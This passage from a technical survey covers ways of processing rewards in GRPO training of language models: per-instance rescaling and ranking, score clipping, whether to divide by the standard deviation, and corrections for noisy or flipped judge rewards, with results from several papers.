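The processing helped a lot in one setting, hurt in another, and made almost no difference in the other two. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the experiment can't separate the effect of calibration from that of weighting.

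### Rescaling before adding up

GRPO removes the scale of the final reward, but not the scales of its components. If the reward is a sum of several scores, the one with the largest range can dominate it. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in programming contests where no perfect solution is known. The policy writes programs, and a tester runs each one on ten instances of a problem and scores the results.

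Suppose program X scores 5,100 on one instance and 20 on another, while program Y scores 5,000 and 80. Adding the scores puts X ahead by 40 points, although Y is only 2% worse on the first instance and scores four times as high on the second. Rescaling the totals cannot recover these relative differences.

Lin and colleagues compared several remedies, which all treat each instance separately before averaging. One divides the scores by their spread on that instance, and another replaces them with ranks. Their own method also uses ranks but gives the best program a large extra reward, so that many copies of a mediocre solution don't outweigh one good one. They trained two models on 12 contest problems with groups of 16 responses. The rating comes from similar contests, and USACO is a set of programming problems with right-or-wrong answers.

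| Reward | Rating, Qwen3-8B | Rating, GLM-Z1-9B | USACO, Qwen3-8B | USACO, GLM-Z1-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 845 | 805 | 40.4% | 32.4% |
| Raw scores | 903 | 886 | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| Scores rescaled per instance | 935 | 929 | 39.6% | 33.1% |
| Ranks per instance | 960 | 931 | 39.7% | 31.9% |
| Ranks with a bonus for the winner | 987 | 962 | 43.3% | 34.3% |

Rescaling per instance raised the contest rating by 32 and 43 points over raw scores, but only the version with a bonus for the winner clearly improved results on USACO. These scores come from running code, so they contain no judge noise. Ranks would be riskier with a language-model judge, because even a meaningless score difference of 0.01 becomes a full step in rank.

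*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when rubric scores are noisy, some criteria can influence the total more than others with the same official weight. A judge gave each response a continuous score on every criterion, based on how much more likely the judge was to answer "yes" than "no". Criteria have more influence when they have a larger gain, which is the gap between the judge's average scores for responses that meet the criterion and responses that don't.

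The rankings got worse when Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion to make all the gains equal. They did the rescaling with the correct labels, which a developer would not normally have. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups with every response in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

Dividing by a small gain also enlarges the noise. Suppose the gain is 20 on one criterion and 2 on another, with a typical random error of 4 on both. After dividing by the gains, both criteria are worth one point, but the typical errors are 0.2 and 2, so the less reliable criterion can now easily overturn a correct ranking.

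Limiting extreme scores worked better. Fan and colleagues split all the scores in a group, across every response and criterion, into a low and a high cluster, then clip each score to the range between the two clusters' medians. This raised the share of perfectly ordered groups to 77.2% and 16.1% on the two datasets. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, the share rose from 37.0% to 42.1% on the harder dataset.

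They also used the clipped scores as a GRPO reward for writing tasks. The policy averaged 52.2 out of 100 on WritingBench over three training runs, compared with 45.8 when trained on raw scores and 43.3 before training. This is stronger evidence than the try-on ablation, and it comes from a language task. Like group calibration, the method limits outliers within a group, but it acts on the separate scores before they are added up, so it can correct how the responses are ranked.

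### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

Dividing by a small number causes the same problem in GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), argues that dividing by each group's standard deviation makes some questions count more than others for no good reason. Older reinforcement learning methods usually normalize across the whole batch, which treats all questions alike. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's update by its length, because doing so gives a long bad answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

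*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows how dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective when rewards are right-or-wrong and groups are large. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, raises the average success rate p, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore weights a small improvement on a question by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 when the policy succeeds half the time, about 3.3 at 10% or 90%, and higher towards the extremes. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every question, so they differ in which questions the policy improves on first.

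*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as a way to set the step size for each prompt automatically, with larger steps where the rewards vary less. But when the responses are equally good, the small variation in their rewards is mostly noise. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove that the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples that minimum.

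*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reconciles the two positions by treating each reward as true quality plus noise. Division helps when the real differences between responses are large compared with the noise, and hurts when the rewards are noisy and close together. This fits the paper's results, where dropping the division helped with a learned reward model but made little difference with exact mathematics rewards. A small study on grade-school mathematics, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), also found little difference. After 80 steps, a model with about one billion parameters reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs with Dr. GRPO, and 52.6% with the standard method. The two Dr. GRPO runs differed from each other by more than their average differed from the standard method.

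Dropping the division can backfire when there are several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. The results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
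| Each reward normalized separately | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the policy never learned the format. Normalizing each reward before adding them worked best, which agrees with the results from programming contests. Error counts split into categories, such as accuracy, grammar and style, could be normalized the same way, but a category in which the judge's counts are only noise would then have as much weight as the others.

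*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that when a group contains both right and wrong responses, the advantages of correct answers tend to be too low on hard questions and too high on easy ones. It also shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but doesn't remove it.

For error counts from a noisy judge, the evidence leans towards not dividing by the group's standard deviation. A developer who drops this division should also avoid group calibration, because dividing by the MAD would bring back the kind of scaling that Dr. GRPO removes.

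### Trusting some groups less

Another approach estimates how much of a group's signal is noise and shrinks the update accordingly. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called Stable GRPO, or S-GRPO. It is meant for cases where a model reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, or the wrong answer after mostly sound reasoning.

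They assume that every right-or-wrong reward has the same probability p of being flipped, independently of the others. If a share r of the group passes, the estimated true share is

t = (r − p) / (1 − 2p)

limited to values between 0 and 1. S-GRPO then multiplies all the group's advantages by

w = (1 − 2p) · √(t(1 − t)) / √(r(1 − r))

This is the correlation between observed and true rewards, and it minimizes the expected squared error in the advantages under these assumptions. The table gives the weights for a group of eight.

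| Responses that pass | Weight if p = 0.10 | Weight if p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Unbalanced groups get less weight because one flip distorts them more. If the only pass in a group of eight is false, all eight advantages should have been zero. When p is 0.15, flips alone would produce at least one pass on average, so S-GRPO gives no weight to a group with a single pass. But this also discards the first real successes on hard problems.

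The researchers trained three models on mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over four tests.

| Policy | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.5% | 53.5% | 56.0% |

S-GRPO did best each time, although the scores for the methods trained for the paper are averages of the three best checkpoints, and two of the Dr. GRPO results come from other papers. When 10% of rewards were deliberately flipped, GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO. With 20% flipped, GRPO learned nothing useful in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving.

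### Correcting for known error rates

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, allow false passes and false failures to have different rates. They measure both on a set of answers whose correctness they know, half of them correct and half with deliberately altered numbers or added bugs. With a false-pass rate a and a false-failure rate b, the corrected reward is

(observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

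One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, wrongly passed 2.0% of incorrect answers and wrongly failed 39.2% of correct ones. With these error rates, the correction changes the reward for a pass to about 1.67 and the reward for a failure to about −0.03. Correct answers pass 60.8% of the time, so their corrected reward averages 1, while incorrect answers pass 2.0% of the time and average 0.

But this correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, so GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The researchers therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without the flips. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the correction multiplies every advantage by the same factor, 1.70 for AceMath, because the researchers use one pair of error rates for all prompts. A developer could get the same effect by raising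 the learning rate and weakening the penalty for drifting from the original model.

This may explain why, in a test with artificial flips, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% on grade-school mathematics with corrected rewards but only 65.7% with perfect ones. The researchers suggest that the correction acts as regularization. Alternatively, the larger effective step, or the weaker drift penalty, may have suited this model better.

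With real reward models and Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy on the same test by 2.3 to 6.7 points. It also helped with GRPO, where the policy was Qwen3-0.6B.

| Reward model | No correction | Rewards corrected | Rewards and standard deviation corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

The first two columns should be almost identical, because GRPO cancels a correction applied only to the rewards. They differ by 3.7 points for the first reward model, which suggests that chance differences between runs can be larger than the gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points from the full correction.

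Both methods address flipped rewards, but they treat unbalanced groups in opposite ways. The table shows the advantage of a passing response in a group of eight when both methods assume that 10% of rewards are flipped in each direction.

| Method | Only one response passes | Four responses pass |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | +1.00 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.88 | +0.50 |
| S-GRPO | +1.11 | +0.80 |
| Noise-corrected GRPO | +4.68 | +1.13 |

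Noise-corrected GRPO is designed to make the update correct on average over many groups, but the update from any single group may be far off. S-GRPO is designed to keep each group's error small, which introduces some bias. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, there is a 38% chance that exactly one passes by mistake, and an advantage of +4.68 would then strongly reinforce a wrong answer. S-GRPO therefore seems safer for small groups.

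Neither method identifies which reward is wrong, so a bad response that passed still has a higher advantage than a good one that failed. Fixing that requires new information, such as a comparison between two responses or a second check. Mao and colleagues show that it matters where a developer uses those checks. Of the 434 groups in which the simulated store mislabelled at least one purchase, 422 had wrong advantages. In the other 12, every label was wrong in the same direction, so the rewards were still equal.

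They therefore checked the groups whose advantages would probably change most. When they checked a quarter of the groups this way, the agents succeeded on an average of 63.7% of 200 test tasks over three runs. The average was 61.2% with random checks and 60.7% when the researchers checked the groups with the most likely mistakes. A developer with a cheap judge and an expensive one could use the same rule to choose which groups to recheck with the expensive one.

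### From right-or-wrong rewards to error counts

S-GRPO and noise-corrected GRPO both assume rewards of 0 or 1, and El Mansouri and colleagues leave richer rewards to future work. The methods come closest to fitting an all-or-nothing factuality reward. But both assume that the chance of a reward being flipped depends only on whether the response is correct, and with factual answers it also depends on length and style. Error rates measured before training would not account for any style that the policy later learns because it earns false passes.

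An error count needs a different correction. GRPO already cancels nonexistent errors that a judge adds equally to every response. A detection rate that is the same for every error needs no correction either, since dividing by it would only multiply every count by the same factor.

Correction matters when the detection rate varies between types of error. Suppose a judge finds half of all major errors and 90% of minor ones. The standard weights of 5 and 1 would become 10 and about 1.1. The penalty for a translation with one reported major error then rises from 5 to 10, while the penalty for a translation with six reported minor errors rises from 6 to 6.7, so their ranking reverses. The correction also doubles the effect of each major error the judge catches, which makes the scores within a single group noisier.

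False alarms penalize longer answers when their number grows with length. If the judge produces one false alarm per hundred words, a 300-word answer gets two more than a 100-word answer in the same group. Subtracting the expected number of false alarms would remove this penalty. But if the estimate were too high, the policy could raise its reward by writing more.

The idea behind S-GRPO carries over more easily. For any score with independent noise, the correlation between observed and true values is

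√(1 − noise variance / observed variance)

A developer can estimate the noise by running the judge twice on a sample of responses. For the toy judge and a response with three errors, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.8 errors. If the error counts in a group have a standard deviation no larger than that, the weight is zero and the group does not affect the policy update. If their standard deviation is 1.6, the weight is 0.87. Dr. GRPO also gives the first group less influence than the second, but still half as much.

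This weighting has not been tested on error counts. A judge that makes the same mistakes in every reading would appear to have no noise, so the groups it scores would get full weight.
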